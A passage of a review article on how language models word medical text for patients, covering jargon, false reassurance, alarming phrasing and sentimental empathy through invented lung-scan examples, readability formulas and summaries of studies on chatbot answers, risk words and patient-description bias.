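# Jargon, false reassurance and alarming wording in what language models tell patients

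## What makes medical writing patient-friendly, and four ways its wording can fail

Patient-friendly medical writing tells patients what their doctors found, what it means for them and what to do next, in words they know and in a tone that fits the facts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a lot of text meant to be patient-friendly, including answers to questions about symptoms, scan reports put into everyday words and draft replies for doctors to send. Researchers have mostly checked whether these texts are medically correct, but a correct text can still leave a patient confused, too calm or needlessly frightened.

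In this invented example, a clinic's message about a patient's chest scan comes in five versions, each with the same facts.

- Plain: "Your scan showed a spot about 7 millimetres wide in your right lung. Most spots this size are harmless, but a few turn out to be an early cancer. We will scan you again in six months to see whether it has grown. If you cough up blood before then, call the clinic the same day."
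- Jargon: "CT thorax: 7 mm right-sided pulmonary nodule. Majority of nodules this size benign; a minority represent early malignancy. Interval CT at 6/12 to assess for progression. If haemoptysis, contact clinic same day."
- False reassurance: "Great news! There is only a tiny spot, about 7 millimetres, in your right lung. Most spots this size are harmless, so please don't worry. A few turn out to be an early cancer, but there is no need to dwell on that. We'll just do another quick scan in six months to see whether it has grown, and you can always call the same day if you happen to cough up blood."
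- Alarming phrasing: "Your scan has revealed a growth in your right lung, and it could be cancer. It already measures about 7 millimetres. A few growths this size turn out to be an early cancer, although most are harmless. We must scan you again in six months to find out whether it is getting bigger. If you start coughing up blood, call the clinic the same day."
- Sentimental empathy: "I am so very sorry to be writing with this news, and my heart goes out to you. Your scan showed a spot about 7 millimetres wide in your right lung. Most spots this size are harmless, but a few turn out to be an early cancer, and I can only imagine the storm of feelings those words must bring. We will scan you again in six months to see whether it has grown. If you cough up blood before then, call the clinic the same day. You are never alone on this journey."

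Jargon is a word or abbreviation that a lay reader does not know, or knows in a different sense from the medical one. "Haemoptysis" (coughing up blood) is an example. "6/12" is British shorthand for six months, but a patient could easily read it as a date. False reassurance is wording that leaves a patient less worried, or less ready to seek care, than the facts justify. Nothing in the third version is untrue, but "great news" and "no need to dwell on that" give a patient little reason to turn up for the second scan.

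Alarming phrasing implies more danger, or a nearer death, than the facts justify, or states a real danger in a needlessly distressing way. The fourth version calls the spot a "growth" and uses the word "cancer" before explaining that most such spots are harmless. Sentimental empathy is expression of feeling that a reader judges excessive, formulaic or out of place in a clinical message. It is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on the reader, and some patients would welcome the fifth version. It can also alarm patients, since people expect condolences when something terrible has happened.

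Factual errors differ from wording faults in that a reader can catch them by checking the source. If the clinic had written "left lung" or "six weeks", anyone with the scan report could have spotted the mistake. The two kinds of fault are hard to separate in at least two common cases. The first is omission. Without the sentence about coughing up blood, every remaining statement is still true, but the patient is less likely to call when it matters. A reviewer could reasonably record that as missing information or as false reassurance. The second is the choice of adverbs. Writing "almost always harmless" instead of "most are harmless" looks like a change of tone, but it also changes the claim about how often these spots turn out to be cancer, and the new claim may be wrong. The number of wording faults a study finds therefore depends partly on how its reviewers classified such cases. This caveat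 applies to close readings such as the University of Aberdeen's study of cancer reports.

### Kinds of jargon

Everyone recognises technical terms and abbreviations as jargon. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for labelling misunderstandings between doctors and patients, distinguishes highly specialised terms from everyday words that have a special meaning in medicine. "Negative" is the standard example of such an everyday word, because negative feedback is bad but a negative test result is usually good. Words such as "fracture" and "benign" fall between the two groups. Patients often only partly understand them, even when they report knowing them, according to research cited in *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon*.

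In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) tested how well 215 adults at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair understood 13 common clinical sentences. None had medical or nursing training. A die roll determined whether each person read the sentences or heard most of them through headphones. For some sentences, people chose between answers such as "good news" and "bad news", and for others they wrote what the doctor meant in their own words.

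| Phrase | What the clinician means | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests show "you do not have an infection in your blood" | No blood infection | 96.7 |
| Cancer screening results "are negative" | No sign of cancer | 96.3 |
| "Your blood culture was negative" | No blood infection | 86.5 |
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Good news | 79.5 |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79.1 |
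| "Nothing by mouth after 4 pm" | Do not eat or drink | 75.3 |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 66.5 |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Good news | 41.4 |
| "Bugs in your urine" | A urinary infection | 28.8 |
| X-ray findings "were quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 20.5 |
| "NPO at 8 am" | Do not eat or drink | 11.2 |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9.3 |
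| "An occult infection" | A hidden infection | 1.9 |

More respondents thought that an occult infection had something to do with a curse than knew what it was. Their errors about cancer matter more. A third did not know that positive nodes meant the cancer had spread, and about a fifth did not recognise a progressing tumour as bad news. In such cases, jargon can falsely reassure patients even when the message contains no comforting words.

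Replacing technical terms helped, up to a point. Nearly seven times as many people understood "nothing by mouth" as understood "NPO", the Latin abbreviation for the same instruction. But a quarter still misunderstood the English version, probably because people don't usually describe eating and drinking as taking something by mouth. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest "You should not have anything to eat or drink." A readability score, which estimates difficulty from word and sentence length, would not detect this kind of problem, since "Your nodes are positive" is four short words.

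The sample was better educated than the US population, with 65% holding at least a bachelor's degree compared with 35% nationally. Participants were also volunteers who had walked up to a university research building. The general public may therefore do worse, though education made a clear difference for only two phrases. Even those two differences may be due to chance, because the team ran 39 such comparisons and about two would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The more confident people were, the more often they were right, so they had some sense of what they didn't know.

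Understanding may have improved with time. In a British survey from 2001, only 52% knew that a progressing tumour was bad news and 43% understood positive nodes. Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that Covid testing taught people what "positive" and "negative" mean to a doctor, but the two surveys covered different countries, so this is a guess. A real letter would give more context than a sentence on its own, but whether people heard or read the phrases made almost no difference, which is some reason to think the results carry over to written messages.

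### Reassurance that soothes and reassurance that explains

Comfort is a normal part of good care, so kind words alone are not false reassurance. Psychologists who study consultations distinguish affective from cognitive reassurance. Affective reassurance addresses feelings through warmth, empathy or general comfort such as "I don't think you should worry". Cognitive reassurance addresses beliefs by explaining the symptoms, explicitly ruling out serious disease, discussing what is likely to happen and checking that the patient has understood. Either can be false, since a doctor can tell someone not to worry when they should, or confidently give them a wrong explanation.

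Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, tested Coia and Morley's theory of how cognitive and affective reassurance interact. In this theory, affective reassurance, which soothes the patient, works quickly but fades. When the pain returns at home, the patient has learned nothing that would help them cope with it. Cognitive reassurance, which gives the patient an explanation, takes longer, but the new understanding lasts. Coia and Morley's bolder claim is that affective reassurance blocks cognitive reassurance, because a soothed patient no longer has the motivation or capacity to take in an explanation.

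Pincus and colleagues screened 16,059 abstracts and found 16 studies that measured both kinds of reassurance in real consultations and then followed the patients. In eight studies, cognitive reassurance was associated with higher satisfaction or fewer concerns right after the visit, and in seven, it was associated with improved symptoms later. Affective reassurance had mixed results right after the visit, and in three of the stronger studies, patients who had received more of it had worse symptoms or less improvement later.

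That does not show that comfort harms people. Doctors may give the most comfort to patients who are already doing badly, and observational studies have trouble distinguishing this from harm caused by the comfort. Two of the three studies adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, which weakens this objection but does not remove it. A later paper, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, linked generic reassurance to patients feeling more able to manage after the visit and to slightly less pain three months later, but not to less disability.

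This evidence also bears only indirectly on messages read on a screen. The 2013 review covered spoken consultations, mostly about pain and other symptoms with no clear cause, and excluded studies of how patients receive test results. On test results, *'No need to worry'*, a study of family doctors, cites earlier findings that reassuring statements about matters such as normal results had no effect on anxiety, lowered it temporarily, or even raised it. Telling patients "don't worry" seems to do little to reassure them, and an explanation seems more likely to help, though it is less certain how far this holds for written results.

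### Breaking bad news

The best-known guide to giving patients bad news is *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000), a protocol written for doctors talking to cancer patients. Each letter of the name stands for one of its six steps.

1. Setting: find somewhere private, sit down, and let the patient choose who else is there.
2. Perception: ask what the patient already understands, before telling them anything.
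3. Invitation: ask how much they want to know.
4. Knowledge: warn that bad news is coming, then give it in small pieces and plain words, checking as you go.
5. Emotions: respond to what the patient feels.
6. Strategy and summary: agree on a plan.

The fourth step is the most useful to writers. Baile and colleagues recommend "spread" over "metastasized" and "sample of tissue" over "biopsy". They warn against bluntness, such as telling someone that they have very bad cancer and will die unless they get treatment immediately. They also advise against "There is nothing more we can do for you", because doctors can still treat pain in a patient they can't cure. This advice covers jargon and both halves of alarming phrasing, as described above.

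The fifth step, an empathic response, is hard to carry out in writing. In the protocol, the doctor notices an emotion, identifies it, works out the reason for it, and only then offers a sentence such as "I wish the news were better." A message written before the patient has reacted can contain only the last part, which may be why sympathy in a letter so easily sounds formulaic. A chatbot can ask a question and wait for the answer, so it could identify the emotion and the reason for it if its makers designed it to.

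Baile and colleagues also hold that it is hard to discuss anything else until a patient's emotion has settled. Coia and Morley's theory predicts nearly the opposite, that soothing gets in the way of explaining. The two views can be partly reconciled, because telling patients they have no cause to be upset gives them a reason to stop listening, while acknowledging that they are upset does not. But whether comfort or facts should come first remains unsettled. The evidence for SPIKES in the original paper was that doctors and students who learned it felt more confident, which is weak evidence of how patients fared.

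A more recent approach is to list harmful phrases. In *Never-Words*, Lee Adawi Awdish, Grafton and Berry (2024) proposed phrases that clinicians should not use with seriously ill people. The phrases came from surveys of clinicians, according to Texas A&M University's *Do No Harm* (2024), and include "circling the drain", "withdrawing care" and "fight" or "battle", which can leave patients feeling that they let their family down by not fighting harder. A cancer-specific survey added "You failed chemo" and "Let's not worry about that now". UBC CPD's table for practising doctors, *Never-Words and Their Possible Alternatives*, has "Everything will be fine" among its ten entries, so it covers false reassurance as well as alarming wording.

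These are doctors' opinions about what hurts patients, and doctors do not all agree. In *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy describes a man waiting for biopsy results on a bladder mass. A chatbot could give him a long list of possibilities, including cancer, which Ramaswamy expects would cause "a three-day anxiety fest". Ramaswamy would tell the patient not to think about it, which is uncomfortably close to "Let's not worry about that now". Perhaps this advice works when it comes from a doctor whom the patient trusts and who will call in a few days.

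The suggested replacements create a new problem when a language model uses them. "She will not get better" becomes "I'm worried she won't get better", and "Everything will be fine" becomes "I'm here to support you throughout this process". Both assume the speaker is a person who is worried and who will be there. A chatbot that writes the second offers support that no clinician has promised.

One remedy for false reassurance is safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should prompt them to seek care, how soon and where. "If you cough up blood before then, call the clinic the same day" covers all three, whereas "Come back if things get worse" leaves the patient to work out what counts as worse and how long to wait. A reassuring message can still be safe if it includes a good safety-netting instruction, provided the reassurance doesn't persuade the patient to skip it. However,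 a long list of dire symptoms can alarm people who will never have any of them.

### Reading level and the PEMAT

The usual standards for patient material concern reading difficulty. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association recommends writing at or below a sixth-grade level, roughly that of an American eleven- or twelve-year-old, and that the National Institutes of Health recommend eighth grade or below. It also cites a US Department of Education figure that 54% of Americans aged 16 to 74 read below a sixth-grade level. If that is right, a leaflet written at a sixth-grade level is still too hard for about half of its readers.

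A grade level doesn't measure whether a text is well organised or whether readers will know what to do after reading it. Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach prepared the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to assess these qualities (*An Instrument To Assess the Understandability and Actionability*). Raters use a checklist to judge the material's understandability, meaning whether patients can make sense of it, and its actionability, meaning whether they can tell what to do. The tool has separate versions for print and audiovisual material. According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, the developers tested its reliability in four rounds with untrained raters and compared its results with consumer testing and readability assessments.

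Both standards detect the first of the four faults much better than the other three. The alarming message about the lung scan has short words, short sentences and a clear instruction at the end, so it would score about as well as the plain one on reading level and lose few points on a checklist of clarity and action.

### How model text reaches patients

Patients meet this writing by three main routes. The most direct is asking a chatbot, whose answer no clinician sees. By OpenAI's own count, in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, such as what a lab result means or what a doctor meant. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports from a Pew Research Center survey that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, though people who have been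 wrongly reassured would presumably say the same, at least at first.

Another route is the simplified report, a medical document rewritten in plain language without changing its clinical meaning. Because the model starts from a text that a clinician wrote, a reviewer can compare the two. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, reviewed 96 studies of language models in health communication and found 23 on simplifying documents: 13 on radiology reports, five on pathology reports and five on discharge summaries. Studies of interactive conversation started later and grew faster, from none in 2023 to 32 in 2025. Of the 96 studies, 83 examined ChatGPT, and only five were randomised controlled trials.

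The last route is the draft reply, a model-written answer to a patient's message that a clinician can edit, send or discard. The clinician can remove a frightening phrase or add a missing warning, but one in a hurry may send the draft unchanged. A sentence like "I am so sorry to hear this" then goes out under the doctor's name, and the patient will think the doctor wrote it unless the clinic tells them otherwise.

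## Counting reading level, jargon, emotion and words for risk in model answers

The easiest way to study the wording of patient-facing text is to count its features. A program can count syllables or medical terms in thousands of answers, and two people with a list of definitions can label every sentence in a few hundred answers as hopeful, frightening or neutral. Other researchers who repeat the count should get a similar result. It is less clear how these counts relate to the text's effect on patients, and for some popular measures the relationship is weak.

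### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

The usual readability score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached. *RephQA* (2025), a test of how readable chatbots' answers to public health questions are, gives the formula as:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"You have suprapubic pain" has four words and seven syllables, or 1.75 syllables per word, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1.75 − 15.59, or about 6.6. Here it is beside two other invented sentences.

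| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have suprapubic pain" | 4 | 7 | 6.6 |
| "You have pain in the lower abdomen" | 7 | 10 | 4.0 |
| "It may be helpful to get your affairs in order" | 10 | 13 | 3.7 |

The formula correctly rates the sentence containing "suprapubic" as the harder of the two about pain, since few people know that the word means just above the pubic bone. But the sentence it rates easiest warns patients that they may die soon, using a euphemism that some will take as advice about paperwork. The formula can't detect that the sentence is frightening or that patients may misunderstand it. Researchers normally apply the formula to whole answers, where one frightening sentence would barely change the score.

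Other formulas use different measures of word difficulty. SMOG and the Gunning Fog index count words of three or more syllables, the Automated Readability Index uses the number of letters per word, and Dale-Chall counts words that are missing from a list of familiar ones. *PlainPairs* (2026), a collection of American prescription-medicine labels, cites a 2013 comparison in which formulas differed by up to five grades on the same health text. It also describes a set of medication guides of which 77% met an eighth-grade target by Flesch-Kincaid but only 11% did by the Fog index.

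The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. In *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), biomedical text simplified by two language models scored as easier to read than human writers' versions on Flesch-Kincaid (grades of about 11.5 and 11.8, against 12.7) but much harder on Dale-Chall (12.4 and 12.3, against 9.4). The models had probably written shorter sentences with less familiar words. A researcher who reports only one formula can therefore determine, deliberately or not, whether the models or the human writers rank higher.

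*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read, and none agreed closely. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.37 for Dale-Chall, which did best. Language models that rated the same summaries came closer, with correlations of up to 0.56.

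One of their examples shows one reason the formulas matched readers' ratings poorly. A summary described acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. Explaining a medical term helps the reader, but the term's long words stay in the text and still raise the grade level.

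Those were summaries of research, and the raters were not patients. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* reports a correlation of about 0.3 between experts' ratings of readability and lower Flesch-Kincaid grades, which is somewhat stronger but still weak. A one-grade difference between two chatbots probably means little, but a difference of five or six grades is harder to dismiss.

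Recent models often still write well above the sixth- to eighth-grade levels that American health bodies recommend. On postpartum depression, *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* found average Flesch-Kincaid grades from 12.6 for ChatGPT-5 to 14.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in between. Here too, the choice of formula changed the grade more than the choice of chatbot did, as ChatGPT-5's answers scored 11.3 by SMOG and 15.9 by the Automated Readability Index. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* found that answers from all five models it tested, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, exceeded the sixth-grade level on every formula.

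The answers that are easiest to read may also leave more out. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) asked three chatbots (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 30 questions about recovery from lumbar fusion, an operation to join bones in the lower back, and requested "clear, patient-friendly" answers. Gemini's answers had the best readability scores, but three neurosurgeons rated them slightly less complete than the other two chatbots' answers. Length doesn't explain this, since it was unrelated to either readability or completeness.

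### Length and emotion in 100 telehealth answers

Burns and colleagues measured both emotion and reading difficulty. They took 100 questions, ten from each of ten specialties, and the doctor's first answer to each from iCliniq, a website where people pay to ask doctors health questions. In May 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no special instructions.

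Two members of the team then labelled every sentence or phrase as neutral or as one of six emotions: anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope and sadness. They ranked the labels in each answer by how much of the text each one covered. Neutral came first in all 100 doctors' answers and in 99 from each chatbot. Fear came first in the other two chatbot answers, which told someone to get urgent care. (The paper's abstract gives the emotion as anger, which looks like a slip.) The doctors' and chatbots' answers differed in which labels came second and third.

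| | Doctors | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| Average Flesch-Kincaid grade | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Compassion in second place | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Compassion in third place | 17 | 20 | 31 |
| Fear in second place | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Fear in third place | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| Hope in second place | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Hope in third place | 13 | 22 | 32 |
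| No third label at all | 58 | 34 | 17 |

The clearest difference was length, with Gemini's answers more than four times as long as the doctors' and about two grade levels harder to read. The doctors often replied with questions, as they would when taking a history, while the chatbots listed possible explanations from most to least likely. Doctors on the site may also have seen details about the patient that the public page left out, which would let them write less. Their answers were still three grades above the sixth-grade target. GPT-4o included a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" in 10% of its answers, and Gemini did in 58%.

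On emotion, the team reports that the odds of fear coming second were about 3.3 times as high in Gemini's answers as in the doctors', with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 7.5 times. They also report that the odds of hope coming second were 80% lower for GPT-4o than for the doctors. This difference mostly comes from the ranking. Hope came second or third in 30 of the doctors' answers and 27 of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o expressed hope about as often, but usually in third place.

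That something else was usually compassion, which by the same addition ranked second or third in all 100 of GPT-4o's answers, 82 of Gemini's and 74 of the doctors'. In its own test, the team found no significant difference between GPT-4o and doctors in how often compassion came second. But the test left out the 13 questions where the doctor's answer was entirely neutral, which is where a compassionate chatbot would stand out most.

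Length complicates all of these comparisons, since a 900-word answer has more room to express a third emotion than a 200-word one. A typical compassionate line from a doctor was "I understand your concern", while one from a chatbot was "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". The chatbots also tended to open and close with a statement of feeling. A patient may welcome one such answer, but could reasonably find the empathy formulaic and sentimental after ten answers with the same opening.

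The labels don't correspond to faults. In the team's codebook, "COVID-19 can be lethal" is an example of fear, although it is true and sometimes worth saying. Gemini's sentences labeled as fear could therefore be good warnings, needless alarm or a mix. "Sounds like you will be fine" is part of an example of neutral text, so a falsely reassuring answer could be coded as neutral. "I can help you find a nearby dermatology clinic" counts as compassion, though many readers would call it an offer of practical help.

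The two coders' agreement was initially between 0.64 and 0.81 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 after they reviewed the answers together twice. The higher figures show that two colleagues could settle their differences, but someone new to the codebook might still disagree with them. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots, so the numbers in the table describe the chatbots as they were in 2025.

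### Finding jargon automatically

The simplest way to detect jargon is with a word list. *RephQA* uses 2,058 terms from Harvard's medical dictionary and reports the share of an answer's words that appear on the list, so a 200-word answer with ten listed terms scores 5%. This works for a purely medical word like "haemoptysis" but badly for "negative" and "positive", because including them flags every ordinary use and omitting them misses the medical use. A listed term also counts the same whether or not the next sentence explains it.

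Another approach starts with human judgement. For a dataset called README, experts marked the terms in sentences from health records that would be hard for someone with a seventh-grade education or less. Developers can train a program on such examples, or ask a general language model whether a word in a given sentence is jargon. Both methods use the context, so in principle they can tell the two senses of "negative" apart.

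Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used README to test a small general-purpose model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and UltraMedical, a version of it with further training on medical text. To test understanding, they showed each model a term in a sentence from a health record and asked it to choose from five definitions. To test identification, they asked it to answer yes or no to whether a layperson would be unlikely to understand the term.

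| | General model | Medical model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding jargon | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

Medical training didn't help. The small gap in understanding may be chance, but the gap in identifying jargon is too large to be chance and persisted when the question was reworded in several ways. More strikingly, both models were close to guessing when identifying jargon, even though they knew most of the definitions. Recognising that other people don't know a word is a different skill from knowing what it means.

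The two models also erred in opposite directions. Among the terms that only one model got right, Keng and Sun found that 196 of the general model's 197 mistakes were missed jargon, such as "dressings" for wound coverings and "compression" for a treatment of vein disease. Of the medical model's 368 mistakes, 367 were false alarms about words such as "elevated" and "vaccination". If used to edit a patient's letter, the general model would leave "dressings" unexplained and the medical model would explain far too much. Keng and Sun traced the false alarms partly to a few internal components that pushed the medical model towards answering "jargon". Adjusting the weight of its components raised its score to 56.1%, still below the general model's.

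However, some of the false alarms may have been correct. All the terms in the test came from README, where experts had marked them as hard for a weak reader. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if a program judged its medical definition to be close to an everyday one in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. "Vaccination" means much the same thing inside and outside a clinic, but some readers may still not know the word. If lay readers had labeled the terms, both models might have scored higher, and their ranking might have changed.

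A model that can recognise jargon may still use it. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* (Saha, Churchill and colleagues, 2026) examined models' answers to 4,643 questions about the two cancers. It compared five general models with three medical ones, all small and free to download. Two experts in health communication and cancer also rated 50 answers from each model, without knowing which model had written them.

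The readability scores and the experts' jargon ratings disagreed almost completely. BioMistral, a medical model, had the best score on Flesch Reading Ease, a close relative of the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and the worst rating for jargon, at 1.49 out of 3. Llama 3, a general model, was the hardest to read on five of six formulas, with a grade above 12, but the experts rated it best for jargon, at 2.11. Saha and colleagues conclude that medical models write more simply and general models write better. The claim about simplicity holds for only two of the three medical models. Meditron's answers were about as difficult as those of Gemma, a general model, and the answers of Alpaca, another general model, were among the easiest.

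The jargon ratings also need some caution. BioMistral received exactly 1.18 on nine of the eleven criteria, including accuracy, compassion and relevance. The raters apparently marked down its bad answers on nearly everything, which may have lowered its jargon rating. More than two-thirds of the questions came from a dataset built on research abstracts, an odd source for patient questions. Llama 3 also ran on settings that always give the same answer, while the other seven models ran on settings that made their word choice partly random.

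Neither comparison supports choosing a medical model for plain language. They are weak evidence about the chatbots most patients use in late 2026, which are far larger and more capable than any model tested.

### What "rare" and "common" mean

Words for risk are an unusual kind of jargon, because everyone knows them but people disagree about what they mean. The European Commission defines a "common" side effect in medicine leaflets as one that between 1% and 10% of people get, but when lay people are asked what "common" means, their average answer is 59%.

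Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested which meaning chatbots follow when they explain words for risk. In March 2025 they sent 800 prompts to each of four models, asking what ten of these words meant, as a patient might. Some questions concerned mild conditions and others severe ones, and some of the imagined patients sounded anxious.

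Most answers gave no number for the size of the risk. The number was missing from 93.5% of answers from GPT-4o, 93.0% from Gemini 2.0, 76.1% from Grok 2.0 and 30.9% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anxious wording in the question multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer and scored as slightly easier to read.

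A model can be right to decline to put a number on "rare", because the word has no agreed meaning outside a medicine leaflet. An honest answer might be that the patient should ask the doctor who used it. But earlier research that Jackson and colleagues cite found that patients tend to prefer numbers, and a model could at least give the official range and say where it applies.

In a second experiment, the team told the models to answer with a single probability. These results are for the four words that have an official definition, and they come from calm questions about mild conditions.

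| Word | European Commission | Lay people (average) | Models (average) | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models follow lay meanings more closely than they follow the guideline. That is a fair summary, but the models differed a lot. For "common", Claude's 16.5% and Grok's 24.5% were nearer to the guideline's upper limit than to the lay average, and Gemini's 65.5% was above both.

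The danger is clearest for "rare". If a leaflet calls a serious side effect rare, meaning that at most 1 person in 1,000 gets it, and a chatbot tells a patient this means "about 4%", the patient will believe the risk is at least 40 times higher than it is and may stop taking a medicine they need. The wrong number has the same effect as alarming wording. Patients can also misunderstand the risk when the chatbot doesn't convert the word to a number. If it copies "common" from a leaflet for a side effect that 5% of people get, many readers will assume it happens to most people. Writing "about 5 in 100 people" avoids both problems.

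The percentages also changed significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was severe, so a model could interpret the same word differently for two patients with the same leaflet. All four models are now several generations old, and their exact percentages are out of date. The gap between official and everyday meanings is still a problem for any new model, because it comes from how people use the words.

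### Changing the description of the patient

Averages over many answers can hide differences in how a model writes to different people. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to play a doctor giving a diagnosis. They wrote 156 patient descriptions that varied by age, sex, education and whether the patient was African, Asian or European. The diagnoses were obesity, chronic heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and pancreatic cancer, each with a short statement of the outlook.

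The patient's education affected reading level most. Claude wrote at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 6.8 for patients with a high-school education or less and about 12.1 for those with a medical degree, while GPT-4o went from 8.3 to 11.2. Children got the easiest text and young adults the hardest. Reading level did not differ consistently by sex or region. Adapting to education seems sensible, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't mention their education. Across all the patient descriptions, the texts averaged roughly ninth to thirteenth grade, depending on the formula.

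Yao and colleagues measured empathy by having the same two models score each text from 1 to 3. They separated cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what the patient is going through) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Cognitive empathy was high for nearly everyone. Texts about Alzheimer's disease generally scored highest on affective empathy and those about heart disease lowest, and the gap was often more than half a point. Texts for patients with a medical degree usually scored lower on affective empathy than texts for patients with a high-school education.

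The team calls these patterns bias, which seems too strong a word for the differences between diagnoses. Their prompts described heart disease as manageable and Alzheimer's disease as having no cure, and a good doctor would also sound different in those two conversations. Lower warmth towards patients with medical training is harder to defend, since a doctor with cancer is presumably as frightened as anyone else. But that result depended on which model did the scoring. For GPT-4o's texts, the gap between the two education groups was 0.30 points when GPT-4o scored them and 0.08 when Claude did, and the smaller gap could easily be chance.

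The judges often disagreed about individual texts, with correlations of 0.46 on Claude's texts and 0.28 on GPT-4o's. On average, GPT-4o gave its own texts 2.68 and Claude's 2.35, while Claude gave GPT-4o's texts 2.34 and its own 2.08. The paper says that GPT-4o inflated the scores of its own texts and Claude marked its own down. The averages fit nearly as well with a simpler reading, in which both judges found GPT-4o's texts warmer by about 0.3 points and GPT-4o scored both models' texts more generously than Claude did.

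Four members of the research team also rated a small sample of GPT-4o's texts. They gave scores close to Claude's and clearly lower than GPT-4o's. They rated the texts for African women lower on affective empathy than those for European women, a difference that did not appear reliably in either automated judge's scores. With ten texts per group and several comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but the comparison is worth repeating with a larger sample.

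Counting can show that one model's answers are longer than another's, that they use harder words, or that fear appears in them more often. The sentence "It may be helpful to get your affairs in order" has ten words and a reading grade of 3.7 whoever receives it. It could be kind to someone who has asked how long they have left and wants time to prepare, but if sent to someone with a curable cancer, it would be both wrong and cruel. Only a reader who knows the patient's situation can see the difference, and a description with five or six facts is still far from a real patient.

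## What clinicians mark as wrong when they read model answers closely

In a test at the University of Aberdeen, GPT-4 gave advice about getting one's affairs in order, and a doctor who read it thought patients would take it to mean they were dying. To find such faults, clinicians go through an answer line by line, mark what they would change and say why. This is slow, so the studies are small, and much of what they record is how clinicians expect patients to react.

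### The Aberdeen study of cancer reports

*Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (Sun, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on reports of cancer team meetings, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and nurses agree on a plan for each patient. Doctors write these reports for each other in dense shorthand, but more and more patients can read their own. Using real reports raised ethical problems, so a colorectal surgeon and an oncologist wrote six realistic mock reports, four about colorectal cancer and two about prostate cancer.

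The team gave the reports to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and set it four tasks. Posing as patients, they asked it to explain the report or give advice, and posing as doctors, they asked it to draft an email telling the patient the results or suggest a plan of care. The questions, which included blunt ones such as "How will I die?", drew on cancer websites, patient forums and clinicians' experience.

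In a pilot, the doctors who had written the reports checked the answers to 184 prompts and sorted the problems into accuracy, language and content. Five clinicians (two cancer specialists and three general practitioners) then annotated 27 answers. Eight lay people annotated 23 answers while imagining they had cancer. Finally, 23 people, including seven clinicians and five people who had had cancer, discussed a set of answers in three focus groups.

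The doctors' examples cover all four wording faults. On jargon, they objected to "suprapubic pain" where "pain in the lower abdomen" would do. They also marked "microacinar adenocarcinoma", a common type of prostate cancer, in a sentence telling a patient what his biopsy had found. They replaced the American "external radiation therapy" with "external beam radiotherapy", which is the term a British hospital will use but is no plainer.

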